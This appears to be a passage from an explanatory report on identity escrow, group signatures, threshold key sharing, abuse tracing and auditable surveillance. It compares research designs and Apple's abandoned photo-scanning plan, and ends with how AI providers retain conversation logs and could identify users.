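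The case is relevant to where key holders should be located. Spreading them across several countries makes it harder for one government to force enough of them to act. But if a government gave one holder a secret order of this kind, the others might not know that that holder's share was no longer under independent control.

The European Union has been more cautious about encryption. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for lawful access to data. The Commission promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to look for ways to give police access while protecting security and fundamental rights. It also aimed to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption tools from 2030. Neither step in itself required companies to escrow keys.

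Another EU law, the 2023 e-Evidence Regulation, may matter sooner to companies that store data. From August 2026 it lets authorities in one member state order certain online service providers in another to hand over electronic evidence, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It does not oblige providers to decrypt anything. Ten days might be enough for several key holders to consider a request with some care, but an eight-hour deadline would put them under much the same pressure that the 1997 report warned about.

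## 1991–2026: anonymous use of a service with a way to identify the user

Clipper's escrow agents held the keys to telephone conversations, whereas the key holders in the hospital example would protect a name. Since 1991, cryptographers have studied how to hide and recover names, mostly outside the dispute over wiretaps. In identity escrow, people use a service anonymously, but a designated party, called the opener, can later identify them.

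### Signing as an unnamed member of a group

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the group signature in 1991. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, it shows only that some member of a group signed a message, not which member. Their example was an office printer that only one department may use. The printer has to verify that each job comes from someone in the department, but it doesn't have to identify the sender. If someone prints far too much, the director should be able to find out who it was and send them a bill.

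In the usual setting, for which *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003) supplied formal definitions, the group has one manager and one public key, and each member has a secret signing key. Kilian and Petrank, in *Identity Escrow* (1998), describe a scheme by Jan Camenisch and Markus Stadler that works roughly like this:

1. To join, a member picks a secret number, computes a tag from it and registers the tag with the manager. The manager issues a certificate that nobody else could have made.
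2. To sign a message, the member encrypts the tag so that only the manager can read it. The member adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the encrypted tag belongs to somebody with a valid certificate, and that the signer knows the secret behind it.
3. To verify the signature, anyone can check the proof against the group's public key.
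4. To open the signature, the manager decrypts the tag and looks up whose it is.

Two signatures by one person look unrelated because each encrypts the person's tag with a new random exponent. The earlier example of threshold decryption used powers of 8, keeping only the remainders after division by 103, with 11 as the private key and 23 as the public key. Using the same numbers, suppose a member's secret is 3, so the tag is 8³ = 100. For one signature, the member draws the random exponent 2 and encrypts the tag as the pair 8² = 64 and 23² × 100 = 61. For the next, the exponent is 5 and the pair is 14 and 72. With realistically large numbers, an outsider could not tell that both pairs contain the same tag, but anyone with the private key can decrypt both pairs to 100.

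Several holders can each have a share of that key, instead of the manager holding it alone. If holders 1, 3 and 5 combine their partial results for 64, they get 14, as before, and dividing 61 by 14 gives 100.

The zero-knowledge proof also solves a problem that Clipper's designers left open. Clipper's receiving chip could not check the encrypted session key. Someone who verifies a group signature cannot decrypt the tag, but the proof shows that it is genuine. Microsoft's *U-Prove ID escrow extension* (2013), a specification for anonymous login tokens, requires a similar proof to stop users from encrypting junk instead of their identity.

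### Protection for the service and for the user

A good scheme needs to offer three guarantees:

- anonymity: without the opening key, nobody can tell which of two members made a signature;
- traceability: even members who collude cannot make a valid signature that the opener is unable to trace to one of them;
- non-frameability: nobody can make a valid signature that opens to a person who did not sign.

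While traceability mainly protects the service, non-frameability protects the user and matters most when the people running the system are dishonest. In the Camenisch–Stadler scheme, the manager sees a member's tag but never the secret it is computed from, so the manager cannot sign as that member. If the manager handed out complete signing keys, it could sign as any member.

Someone also has to match the tag to a member. If the only evidence is the manager's own list, the manager can accuse the wrong person. In later schemes, members sign their tags when they join, and the opener publishes a proof that it decrypted correctly, so a court could check the accusation.

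An escrowed AI log like the one in the hospital example has no equivalent protection. The provider fills in the name and the user signs nothing, so the provider could have made up any evidence in the record that the user was involved.

### Anonymous until something goes wrong

Kilian and Petrank had in mind services such as car parks, toll roads and websites. A garage normally needs to know only that a driver is allowed in. But if someone commits a murder there, the owner and the police have good reason to ask who was inside. Another example is a children's chat room where the administrator does not know who the users are, but the police can identify them if someone arranges drug deals there.

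They divided the group manager's job between an issuer, which admits users, and one or more escrow agents, which can identify them. The service checks that a user has a certificate and has put a valid identity in escrow. It keeps the encrypted identity and hands it to the escrow agents only if there is trouble.

Kilian and Petrank saw two advantages of identity escrow over the escrow of messages. It can increase privacy, because the usual alternative is to give one's full name. Also, at least one party wants the system to work. Two people on the telephone gain nothing from police access and can agree to bypass it, as Clipper's critics showed. A garage, however, can turn away a driver whose escrowed identity fails the check. An AI provider could refuse users on the same grounds.

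The escrow agents also can't identify users on their own, because the service has the records. They could be "dormant" most of the time, with their equipment in a bank vault. In the most extreme version, a user could encrypt an identity for any organisation with a public key, and the organisation would learn of its role only when asked to reveal a name. This is convenient, but an organisation that never agreed to the role might well refuse.

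Dividing the jobs created new problems. In the modified Camenisch–Stadler scheme, the escrow agent can recover the tag, but only the issuer knows whose it is, so nobody can identify the user if the issuer closes down or refuses to help. Kilian and Petrank suggested that the issuer could keep sending its list to the escrow agent, but noted that requiring both parties to cooperate might be a useful extra safeguard. Their own scheme separated the two roles more completely, but its basic form allowed the issuer to impersonate users.

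They acknowledged that they had proved little and said readers should imagine every statement about security as beginning "Well, it sure looks to us that...".

### Dividing the opener's power, and one attempt that failed

Kilian and Petrank thought it prudent to use several escrow agents and expected that most of their protocols could accommodate them. In 2020 Camenisch and four colleagues published a group signature scheme in which a threshold number of issuers must cooperate to admit a member, and a threshold number of openers must cooperate to identify a signer. A corrupt issuer holding the whole issuing key could admit fictitious members, whose signatures the openers could not trace to a real person.

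A simpler protocol shows how a split can fail. In 2003 Marshall and Molina-Jiminez proposed dividing a user's identity among several "token providers", using only ordinary encryption and signatures. The user, Alice, chooses the providers. If she picks three, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice sends the first provider a signed request. The provider encrypts her public key, which identifies her, so that only it can decrypt the result, and signs it.
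2. She sends this token anonymously to the second provider, which adds another layer of encryption and a signature, and then to the third, which does the same.
3. She gives the finished token to the service, along with a temporary key for their communications.
4. If the service complains about her, an adjudicator decides whether the complaint is justified. If it is, the three providers remove their layers in reverse order.

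Alice's identity was supposed to remain secret as long as at least one of the three was honest. Mukhamedov and Ryan, in *On Anonymity with Identity Escrow* (2005), found that it might not. In a 2006 talk, *Anonymity with Identity Escrow*, they listed the main flaws:

- any token provider, or the service, could make any user appear responsible for misuse;
- the service and the first token provider could identify Alice without the other two;
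- the service could get her identity revealed by making a false complaint.

Alice could be framed because someone could create a token without her participation, and nothing linked the token to the temporary key she used with the service. These flaws were in the contents of the messages, so exploiting them didn't require breaking the encryption. Identifying Alice was supposed to require all three providers to agree, but two parties could do it, including the service she was using anonymously.

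In Mukhamedov and Ryan's repaired version, Alice creates a new key for the service and builds it into the token from the start. Nobody can make the token without her, and only she has the matching private key. The adjudicator now signs the evidence against that particular key instead of a plain "yes", as in the original protocol. Before revealing anything, a provider also re-encrypts parts of what it has received and compares the results with the token to check that all the pieces come from the same session.

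Mukhamedov and Ryan tested this version with ProVerif, a program that analyses a formal model of a protocol. They checked that Alice's service key stayed secret, that nobody could blame an honest user for someone else's misuse, and that one honest provider was enough to preserve anonymity. They called the results strong evidence rather than an exhaustive proof, and published a fuller analysis in 2010. The repaired protocol still needs every provider to take part in unmasking, so a single provider can prevent it by not taking part, as with any split that requires every share.

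A system that escrows the names in an AI log could have the same kind of fault if nothing tied an approved complaint to the right conversation and name.

### Blocking an abuser without learning the name

A service may not need users' names if it only aims to stop abuse. Wikipedia, for example, blocks most editing through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Tor sends traffic through a chain of relays, usually three, and each relay has only its neighbours' addresses. Wikipedia therefore sees the last relay's address instead of the user's, and can't block one vandal by address without blocking everyone else who uses that relay.

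Nymble, first described in 2007, lets a website block a vandal who uses Tor without blocking other Tor users. It divides information about the user between two managers, so that neither has both the user's IP address and the name of the website. The user first connects directly to the pseudonym manager, which replaces the IP address with a code. The user then sends the code through Tor to the Nymble manager, which issues a day's supply of tickets for a particular website, each valid for a few minutes.

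The tickets look unrelated. If the user vandalises a page, the website sends the ticket to the Nymble manager and gets back a value from which it can calculate that user's remaining tickets for the day. The calculation works only forwards, so the website cannot connect the user to anything they did before the complaint.

BLAC ("blacklistable anonymous credentials"), also from 2007, does not need the managers. Each user has a certified secret number x. At every login, the user's computer picks a random value s, combines it with the website's name to get a number h, and sends a ticket containing s and hˣ. To block someone, the website adds that person's ticket to a list. Everyone who logs in later must prove, in zero knowledge, that their secret did not produce any ticket on the list.

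| | Nymble | BLAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who could unmask a user | The two managers, if they colluded | Nobody |
| Work for each login | About a millisecond for the website | Grows with the number of blocked tickets |
| How long a block lasts | Until the day's tickets run out | As long as the ticket stays on the list |
| How an abuser could return | With a new IP address | With a second credential |

In both systems a website can block someone for any reason, without showing evidence. This is easier to accept than unmasking users at will, because a user blocked by mistake loses access to only one website. In the hospital example, blocking would stop the attacker from using the model, but it would not help the police find the attacker or warn them if the attacker switched to another provider.

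### Seldom: a vote before the police learn an address

Two network designs from 2026 come with detailed measurements. Wagner, Matzutt and Henze (2026) add identity escrow to Tor in *SELDOM*. They argue that many law-abiding people avoid Tor because of its association with crime, and might prefer a network on which the police could identify criminals. They cite a study in which 61% of Americans said they would like to do more to protect their privacy but only 2% had used an anonymity network. These figures don't show that the others stay away because they fear being associated with criminals.

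Before connecting, the user's computer gets a certificate that links a temporary key to its IP address and the time. The entry relay checks the certificate and encrypts it under a threshold scheme whose key shares are held by a consortium. Each later relay adds a layer that identifies the relay before it. The exit relay, the last in the chain, stores the result in a database. For every connection, it also stores a short record, signed by the user's computer, of the destination, the time and the exit relay's address.

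To identify someone, the police find the record that matches the traffic they are investigating and send the consortium a reasoned request. If enough members vote for it, they show proof of the vote to the exit relay, which reveals which encrypted identity belongs to the record. The members then remove the layers of encryption and check each relay's signature. For the innermost layer, they send their partial results only to the police, so the consortium never sees the address.

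The police learn an IP address rather than a name. They would still have to find out who was using it, and the address might belong to an innocent person whose computer a criminal had taken over.

Wagner and colleagues suggest a consortium of judges from several countries, privacy advocates, and companies such as Mozilla and Apple. They leave open how large it should be and how it should vote. Decryption would require more members than approving a request, so some who voted against the request would have to help carry it out. This is meant to make secret collusion harder, but if the outvoted members refuse to help, a request in effect needs the higher number of members to agree.

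The system added 3.2 to 4.3 milliseconds to setting up a path through the network and about 1.5 milliseconds to opening a connection. These measurements come from nine relays on a single server. On the real network, ordinary delays would hide the added time. Two years of records for a network the size of Tor would take an estimated 636 terabytes, based on 2018 traffic measurements. With 75 consortium members taking part, unmasking one user took 33 seconds of computing, not counting network delays or the hours or days that people would need to decide.

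The directory authorities, which manage the list of relays, can test exit relays with fake cases. An authority sends its own traffic through the network and then asks the consortium to unmask it. The exit relay cannot tell this request from a real one, so if it passes regular tests but fails in an important case, it is less likely to have lost its keys by coincidence, and the police have more reason to suspect that it is protecting the client. The tests may not expose a relay that behaves honestly for everyone except one client, but unmasking that client would show which relay had misbehaved.

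The design is weaker against framing. The authority that issues the certificates could conspire with an entry relay to invent a user with any IP address. Wagner and colleagues reply that such powerful adversaries could incriminate people in other ways, and that courts have required more evidence than an address. Both points are fair, but an address that a consortium has recovered through a chain of valid signatures may look like stronger evidence than it is.

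They also compare the risk of collusion with that in Tor, where the relays on a user's path can already identify the user by working together. They consider a publicly known consortium much less likely to conspire than randomly chosen relays. That seems right for a single user. However, a corrupt consortium and one exit relay could identify everyone whose traffic had left through that relay for as long as the records existed, whereas conspiring Tor relays could identify only users whose paths they share.

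### Lacan: a rule that a computer can check

None of the designs described so far defines what counts as misuse. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026) requires every website to publish a "contract", a yes-or-no test that any computer can run on a message and that always gives the same answer for the same message. For example, a contract could test whether a message contains a word from a public list. Users can read the contract before they connect, and a website cannot apply a new version to earlier sessions.

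At the start of a session, the user signs with a type of group signature. Every relay then keeps a 32-byte fingerprint of each packet of data it forwards, for a day in the example the researchers give. If a message breaks the contract, the website reports it to a trusted verifier, which:

1. runs the test on the message;
2. checks that the encrypted packet really decrypts to that message;
3. retraces the path from relay to relay and asks each one whether the packet passed through it;
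4. opens the user's signature if more than half of the relays say yes.

The website gets the user's identity and a "trapdoor", a value that lets it recognise and refuse that user's later sessions. Lacan therefore identifies the user and also allows the kind of blocking that Nymble offers.

The relays' confirmation protects the user from a dishonest website, which shares the key to the conversation and could otherwise write an abusive message itself, encrypt it and blame the user. Takada and colleagues criticise earlier designs in which a website could report a whole session without identifying the offending packet. The signed record in Seldom has a similar limitation, since it proves that a user connected to a certain address at a certain time but not what the user sent.

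Like the website, an AI provider has the text of the conversation and could change it. In Lacan, relays that the user chose can contradict a false report, but the key holders in the hospital example would have no independent record to compare with the provider's.

Setting up a Lacan session takes the user and the website about 100 million processor cycles each, or a few hundredths of a second. Handling each packet then takes about 10,000 cycles, and a relay using eight processor cores forwarded more than 14 gigabits per second. At 5.4 gigabits per second, a day of fingerprints would fill 3.6 terabytes, which ordinary server disks can hold.

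Lacan gains this speed by giving up some anonymity. Relays can confirm a packet only if it looks the same all along the path, so an eavesdropper who sees both ends can follow it. Lacan protects a user against one dishonest party on the path, but not against a state that watches much of the network. It also needs five relays, compared with Tor's three, to prevent the relays that can identify the user from identifying the relays that can identify the website. If half or more of the relays on the path are dishonest, the verifier can no longer tell who is lying.

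The original design trusts a single verifier. Takada and colleagues describe how several could share the job, with more than half needed to open a signature. They also consider letting the verifiers themselves judge whether a message is malicious, but acknowledge that this would make it harder to hold websites responsible for false reports.

Recognising misuse like that in the hospital example would take that kind of judgement, because each message on its own might break no rule. Much like Seldom's consortium, the key holders would vote on a written request, and no proof could show that they had voted wisely.

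### How little of this people use

These ideas have spread slowly outside research. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) reviews anonymous credentials, which are closely related to group signatures and let people prove facts such as their age without giving their name. After some 25 years of work, researchers understand these credentials well, but few services use them. Most websites still rely on passwords or let users sign in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, which can then see every service they visit.

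One obstacle is that common software libraries often lack the necessary mathematics, as Mukhamedov and Ryan complained in 2006. Another is that the proofs cover only part of what a service can see. Slamanig assumes that something like Tor perfectly hides IP addresses and other network data. Even then, a user is hidden only among the people who could have presented the same facts. If an AI company offered a model only to approved security researchers and a country had three of them, a signature proving membership and a time zone might narrow the search to those three.

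Direct anonymous attestation, a relative of the group signature, did reach a mass market. Since the 2000s, it has been part of the standard for the security chips in many personal computers. It lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Its designers deliberately left out the opener, so nobody has a key that reveals which chip made a particular signature. If a chip's secret key leaks, others can still reject that chip's signatures.

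## 2014–2026: systems that release names at a threshold, and checks on key holders

Seldom's consortium has to vote before the police learn a user's address. Other systems count events instead, and keep an accusation, a photograph or a sender's name secret until enough of the same kind have occurred.

### Allegations that open one another

A student harassed by a professor may be willing to complain only if other students do too. An allegation escrow lets the first student record a complaint that stays sealed until somebody else accuses the same professor. Project Callisto built one for American universities. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2020) reports that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted it. Students who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the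 average delay before reporting fell from eleven months to four. The visitors may already have been more inclined to report, so the first figure probably overstates the escrow's effect.

Callisto held the allegations itself and released one when a second matched it. Anyone who could hack or pressure Callisto might therefore read them all. Arun and colleagues designed a system that divides this power among several key holders:

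1. Well before they have anything to report, users prove who they are, for example with a passport, and register a batch of one-time keys. The key holders learn who is registering, but each gets only a share of every key.
2. To file an allegation, a user connects anonymously, for example through Tor, and presents one of these keys. Each key holder can check that it belongs to a registered person, but no minority of them can find out whom.
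3. The user encrypts the text of the allegation and divides the decryption key among the key holders. The user also divides up a scrambled form of a short description, such as the name of the accused and the type of offence, and chooses how many matching allegations there must be before this one opens.
4. The key holders jointly compute a code from each description. Identical descriptions produce identical codes, so the key holders can spot a match without seeing the name.
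5. When enough allegations match, the key holders combine their shares to read the texts and identify the accusers.

Suppose three people accuse the same man and choose thresholds of two, three and five. No allegation opens, because no group of them is large enough to meet every member's threshold. If a fourth accuser chooses three, the allegations with thresholds of two, three and three open together, and the one with a threshold of five stays closed.

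The secrecy depends on an honest majority of key holders. With five key holders, any three could open every allegation early, but two could not, even with help from dishonest users. Matching requires all five, so any one of them can halt the system by refusing to take part, although the others can tell which one refused.

Arun and colleagues ran a prototype on up to nine cloud servers, spread from Virginia to Mumbai. Registering a key took tens of seconds, mostly because the servers had to wait for one another's messages, and the system could process only a few allegations a minute. That is probably fast enough for something people do rarely. The work for each new allegation does not increase with the number the system already holds.

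No allegation escrow can stop people from lying. To find out whether anybody has accused him, a guilty man could file a false allegation against himself and see whether it opens another. The main protection is that his own identity would then also go to the authorities. He might try to avoid this by choosing a threshold so high that his allegation would never open, and bribing one key holder to tell him about any matches. The design prevents this by letting key holders compare two allegations only if both need the same number of further matches, so that they would open together. Accusers cannot always withdraw an allegation, because a liar could use withdrawal to remove the evidence.

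The system can also produce errors even when nobody lies, because it compares descriptions letter by letter. It might match accusations against two people with the same name, and it would miss a match if one victim chose "sexual harassment" from the list of offences and another chose "sexual assault".

### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to search its American customers' iCloud photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Before uploading a photo, the customer's phone would compute a NeuralHash, a short code designed to stay the same if somebody resized or slightly edited the picture. The phone would compare this code with an encrypted list of codes from child protection organisations, in a way that hid the result from the phone.

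The phone would then attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo. Each voucher would contain a small copy of the picture and a share of a key specific to the account. Apple's servers could extract the share only if the photo matched the list. Apple planned to set the threshold at about 30 matches. Below that, Shamir's scheme would keep the shares from revealing anything about the key. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could decrypt the small copies of the matching photos, and an employee would look at them before closing the account and reporting the customer.

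Apple knew all along whose account each voucher came from, so the threshold protected the photos rather than the customer's identity. There were also no independent key holders, and Apple collected all the shares and could combine them without anyone else's agreement.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million innocent photos, and Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, a customer with 100,000 photos has about a one in ten chance of at least one false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of thirty false matches is less than one in 10⁶⁰.

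The calculation covers accidental errors, but an attacker could cause many errors at once. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different pictures with the same code. In principle, someone could send a victim thirty harmless-looking pictures that matched the list, and some might end up in the victim's iCloud library. Apple replied that this was not the final version, that its servers would check matches with a second, secret method, and that an employee would see that the pictures were harmless. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on safeguards other than the threshold.

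More than five years later, the technical objection looks stronger. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), a letter with 594 signatories about proposed EU rules, warns that all widely used methods of this type are much less precise and secure than their developers first claimed. It adds that targeted attacks could produce false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people.

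Critics also feared that a government might order Apple to add other codes to the list, such as that of a banned political cartoon, which the same software could then search for. Apple promised to refuse such orders and to use only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. But outsiders could not inspect the images behind the codes, because possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime.

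Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter, one of its privacy executives gave reasons similar to those of the critics: scanning would create new opportunities for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. The main objections concerned what the system counted and who could change the list, rather than the secret sharing.

### Tracing a message that many people report

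Services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, can't read their users' messages and depend on recipients to report abuse. But a recipient may know only who forwarded a message, not who first sent it. Message tracing attaches the originator's encrypted identity to each message and every forwarded copy.

The earliest schemes let the platform trace any message that a recipient reported, even a harmless one. Later designs required several reports, or allowed tracing only for messages on a list of forbidden content. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, presented in February 2026, explain how each can fail. A dishonest platform can create as many fake recipients as it needs to reach the threshold, and whoever keeps the list can secretly add an innocent message. They therefore require enough reports,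 a match with the list and a review of the message:

1. Each recipient who reports the message sends the platform one share of a key. The platform can check that the reporter is a registered user and discard repeat reports without learning who the reporter is. With enough shares it recovers the report, but the message inside is still encrypted.
2. A regulator can decrypt the message only if it is on the regulator's list. If so, the regulator removes one layer of encryption from the originator's identity.
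3. A moderator reads the message and, if it really is abusive, removes a second layer.
4. The platform removes the last layer and learns who the originator was.

The regulator and the moderator must each prove that they removed their layer correctly, so neither can substitute another person's identity.

Wang and colleagues argue that one honest party, whether the platform, the regulator, the moderator or the recipients, is enough to prevent abuse. The recipients seem the weakest protection, because one dishonest recipient could forward a message to many fake accounts, which could then report it. Wang and colleagues say that fake accounts are a problem for any system that counts reports. Tracing also needs the platform, the regulator and the moderator, so any of them can block a justified trace.

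The scheme adds only about 600 bytes and 1.3 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte message, and combining 60 reports takes 53 milliseconds. However, a list of ten million forbidden messages would take up 320 megabytes on every user's device.

The scheme can also name the wrong person. If someone pastes an abusive message into a new one instead of forwarding it, the system records that person as the originator. Wang and colleagues consider this unavoidable. The platform could also frame a user if it generated the users' secret keys, because it could then forge the tracing data for any message. Letting users generate their own keys prevents this, but then they can no longer plausibly deny having sent a message.

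*Threshold Reporting Protocol for Traceability in Anonymous Social Networks* (Blazy and Mallordy, 2025) combines counting and judgement in another way. An authority checks the abuse reports, and a user loses anonymity only when the number of valid reports against them reaches the threshold. If the authority checks properly, malicious users cannot reach the threshold by filing many baseless reports.

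All of this assumes that the encryption cannot be broken. The prototype by Wang and colleagues uses elliptic curves, as does much everyday encryption. In December 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography. It is unclear whether the vulnerability affects the prototype's curve. If it does, an attacker could recover identities without the help of the regulator, the moderator or the platform. Blazy and Mallordy also offer a version based on lattices, a different kind of mathematics meant to resist quantum computers.

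### Counting events or judging a case

A count and a vote by key holders can go wrong in different ways.

| System | What releases the secret | What could trigger it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation escrow | Enough matching accusations | False accusations, or two accused people with the same name |
| Apple's plan | About 30 matching photos, then a check by an employee | Doctored pictures or a corrupted list, if the employee misses the mistake |
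| Message tracing with reports, a list and a review | All three conditions | Fake accounts, a corrupted list and a careless moderator together; or a user who copied someone else's message |
| The hospital example | Agreement by three of the five bodies | A misleading request, pressure on the bodies or a secret deal |

A count fixes the rule in advance, so nobody can relax it for an unpopular user, and nobody needs to read anything until the system reaches the threshold. But a count is only as reliable as the events it counts. Thirty accusations from thirty people with verified passports are much harder to fake than thirty reports from free accounts.

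Key holders can consider context, such as whether a user who asked about a hospital's network was hired to test its security. Fake accounts can't vote, but someone can still mislead the key holders. If the provider sends all five bodies the same inaccurate summary, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring four votes instead of three would hardly help.

It is also unclear what an AI provider would count. The hospital is not part of the conversation, so there is no recipient to report misuse. The obvious option is to count warnings from the provider's own software, but a program that wrongly flags a security researcher's work once will probably do so every time, so thirty warnings would be much weaker evidence than thirty independent witnesses.

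### When key holders collude

If the key holders reveal a name, at least three of them took part. That doesn't prove they had a good reason, and if they acted in secret, others may never find out which ones were responsible.

In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, holders 1, 3 and 5 can recover the whole curve as well as the secret, 11, so they can also calculate holder 2's share, which is 4, and holder 4's share, which is 2. If they sell those two shares along with one of their own, they cast suspicion on two innocent people. They can also sell the secret itself, which doesn't reveal who computed it because any three holders would get 11.

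Boneh, Partap and Rotem call this a risk-free profit in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2023). They were mainly concerned with blockchains that keep transactions encrypted until their order is final. Someone who could read the transactions early could profit from them, and so might bribe the key holders for access.

The remedy builds on traitor tracing, which cryptographers developed for products such as DVD players, where every player has its own decryption key. If a pirate builds an illegal player from the keys of several legal ones, investigators can test it and identify at least one of those keys. In the threshold version, each holder's key material follows a different pattern. Suppose some holders build and sell a program that decrypts anything, and an investigator obtains a copy. The investigator feeds it deliberately malformed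 ciphertexts and observes which ones it can decrypt. This works even if the program's code is unreadable, because the investigator only needs to run it.

The guarantee depends on how many holders colluded:

- If there were enough of them to decrypt on their own, tracing identifies at least one.
- If there were too few, their program also needs partial results from other holders. Tracing still identifies one of the colluders, provided the program works whenever it has enough partial results.
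- If the program works only with exactly the missing number of partial results, tracing is impossible, but an investigator who already suspects a particular group can confirm it.

In the 2023 scheme, only someone with a secret tracing key can run the test. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, removed that restriction so that anyone who obtains the program can trace it, which matters if the investigator might be protecting the culprits.

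In 2021, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing, which applies a similar idea to the shares themselves. Each share includes a part that only its holder knows. A leaked share can therefore serve as evidence against its holder, but a dishonest dealer can't fabricate such evidence against an innocent one. The shares in the original scheme were very large, but in 2024 Boneh, Partap and Rotem reduced them to about twice the length of the secret.

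Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, criticise both schemes for assuming that an investigator can query the seized device twice, which would be impossible if the device destroyed itself after one use. Their own version links each share to its holder's identity and lets holders check the shares they receive, so that every reconstruction that follows the protocol shows who took part. They argue that buyers will insist on shares that pass these checks, because applications will reject any others. That argument seems less convincing for an escrow of names, because somebody who has copied the encrypted log can decrypt it with the key alone, without using an application that checks shares.

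Tracing also does little about the most likely abuse of an escrowed log, in which three key holders quietly decrypt one name and pass it on, because this leaves no program or share for an investigator to test. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that colluders could offer decryption as an anonymous service and shut it down if they noticed a test. They think buyers might refuse, because the key holders would read the secret first and could exploit it themselves. A trader would worry about that, but a government looking for a dissident would probably not care that the key holders also learned the name.

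Even without collusion, one flaw could expose all five institutions' shares if they run the same software. For allegation escrows, Arun and colleagues suggest running several independently written versions on different hardware and stopping the system if the results differ. This would cause interruptions, but they consider security more important than availability for such a system.

### Public records of access

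Clipper's escrow agents kept logs of the keys they released, but the public had to trust the government to keep those logs honestly. Since 2014 researchers have tried to make such records harder to avoid or falsify.

That year Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh proposed a way to carry out court orders for stored records such as telephone data. Investigators could decrypt only the records an order covered, and only with help from separate decryption authorities. An auditor could check afterwards that everyone had followed the order.

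In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and four colleagues designed a system for secret surveillance orders in US courts. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments, like the one in Kilian and Leighton's scheme, on a public ledger that nobody could alter later. They could then prove that they had followed certain rules without opening the commitments, and courts could publish statistics without identifying individual cases. *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, by Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, explains that this approach is weak because nothing forces anyone to make an entry before using a key. A company that holds the keys can still use them secretly by making no entry.

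Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer tried to close this gap in 2021. In their scheme, decryption is impossible without publishing a warrant on the ledger, so every access leaves a record. For messages sent before the warrant, however, the scheme needs extractable witness encryption, which lets anyone who can show that a certain statement is true decrypt a message. No one has an efficient and secure version of this tool, and Fetzer and colleagues think a fully general one is unlikely to exist.

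Their own design, from 2023, relies on key holders again. The system's operator keeps one part of the secret that identifies a user, and a committee can decrypt the other. The police must prove to the committee that they have a warrant signed by a judge, and each request is recorded on the ledger. The public sees statistics, while an auditor can examine individual decisions. Committee members change regularly and remain anonymous until they have done their work, so an attacker does not know whom to bribe. Even a corrupt majority of the committee could not identify a user without the operator's part.

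The researchers' sample application is close to an escrow of names, because it lets the police discover who sent an encrypted message but not read it. The application produces such large ciphertexts that the researchers say it is not yet practical.

One reason to appoint a court or a civil liberties group as a key holder is that people may trust a body they can identify and whose decisions they can criticise. Hiding the committee's members makes them harder to bribe, but it conflicts with this reason because it also makes them harder to hold to account.

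In any of these systems, the record can prove that a warrant existed, but not that the judge was right to sign it. Somebody has to read the entries and have the power to act on them. Fetzer and colleagues suggest a neutral investigative committee as the auditor, but warn that it must be chosen carefully because it would itself be very powerful.

### When a key holder loses a share

A key holder can also do harm by accident. In the cryptographers' election of 2025, one lost share made the result unreadable. Schneier names the trustee who lost it as Moti Yung, who thirty years earlier had shown with Yair Frankel how to borrow an innocent person's access field on a Clipper chip. Long experience with escrow evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the association changed its rule to require two of the three shares instead of all three, and promised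 the trustees written procedures.

The association could hold the vote again, but an AI provider could not ask the users in an old log to identify themselves again. A name escrow might also go years without a request, and a missing share might go unnoticed in that time. In the hospital example, losing two shares would give each remaining body a veto, and losing a third would make the names unrecoverable.

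## 2023–2026: who can read AI service logs and name the user

The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced for their logs in 2026 divide control over business customers' conversations between the company and the customer. Neither company announced a role for independent key holders in naming a user. Both left consumer accounts as they were, so a company's reviewers can still read a consumer's flagged conversation and its staff can look up the account behind it.

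From March 2023, OpenAI kept the data that customers sent through its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Eligible businesses could instead get zero data retention, under which OpenAI promised not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Anthropic offered a similar arrangement.

### Anthropic's thirty-day copy

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards called Fable 5. A bank with a zero-retention agreement could keep using other models on the old terms, but had to accept 30 days of storage to use these two. The policy changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

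Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. According to *API and data retention*, the company may hold a flagged conversation for up to two years, even if the customer has zero retention. The conversations most likely to lead to a user being named can therefore be kept the longest, including any that the software flagged by mistake.

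When customers use AI models through another company's cloud, that company may also hold their data. Anthropic says that data retained through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models, stays with Amazon Web Services (AWS). But AWS documents a Bedrock setting, required for some models, that lets AWS keep customers' data and share it with the model's developer.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-retention policy would be unpopular and might "pose real risks to our business success". The company went ahead because it considered retention essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

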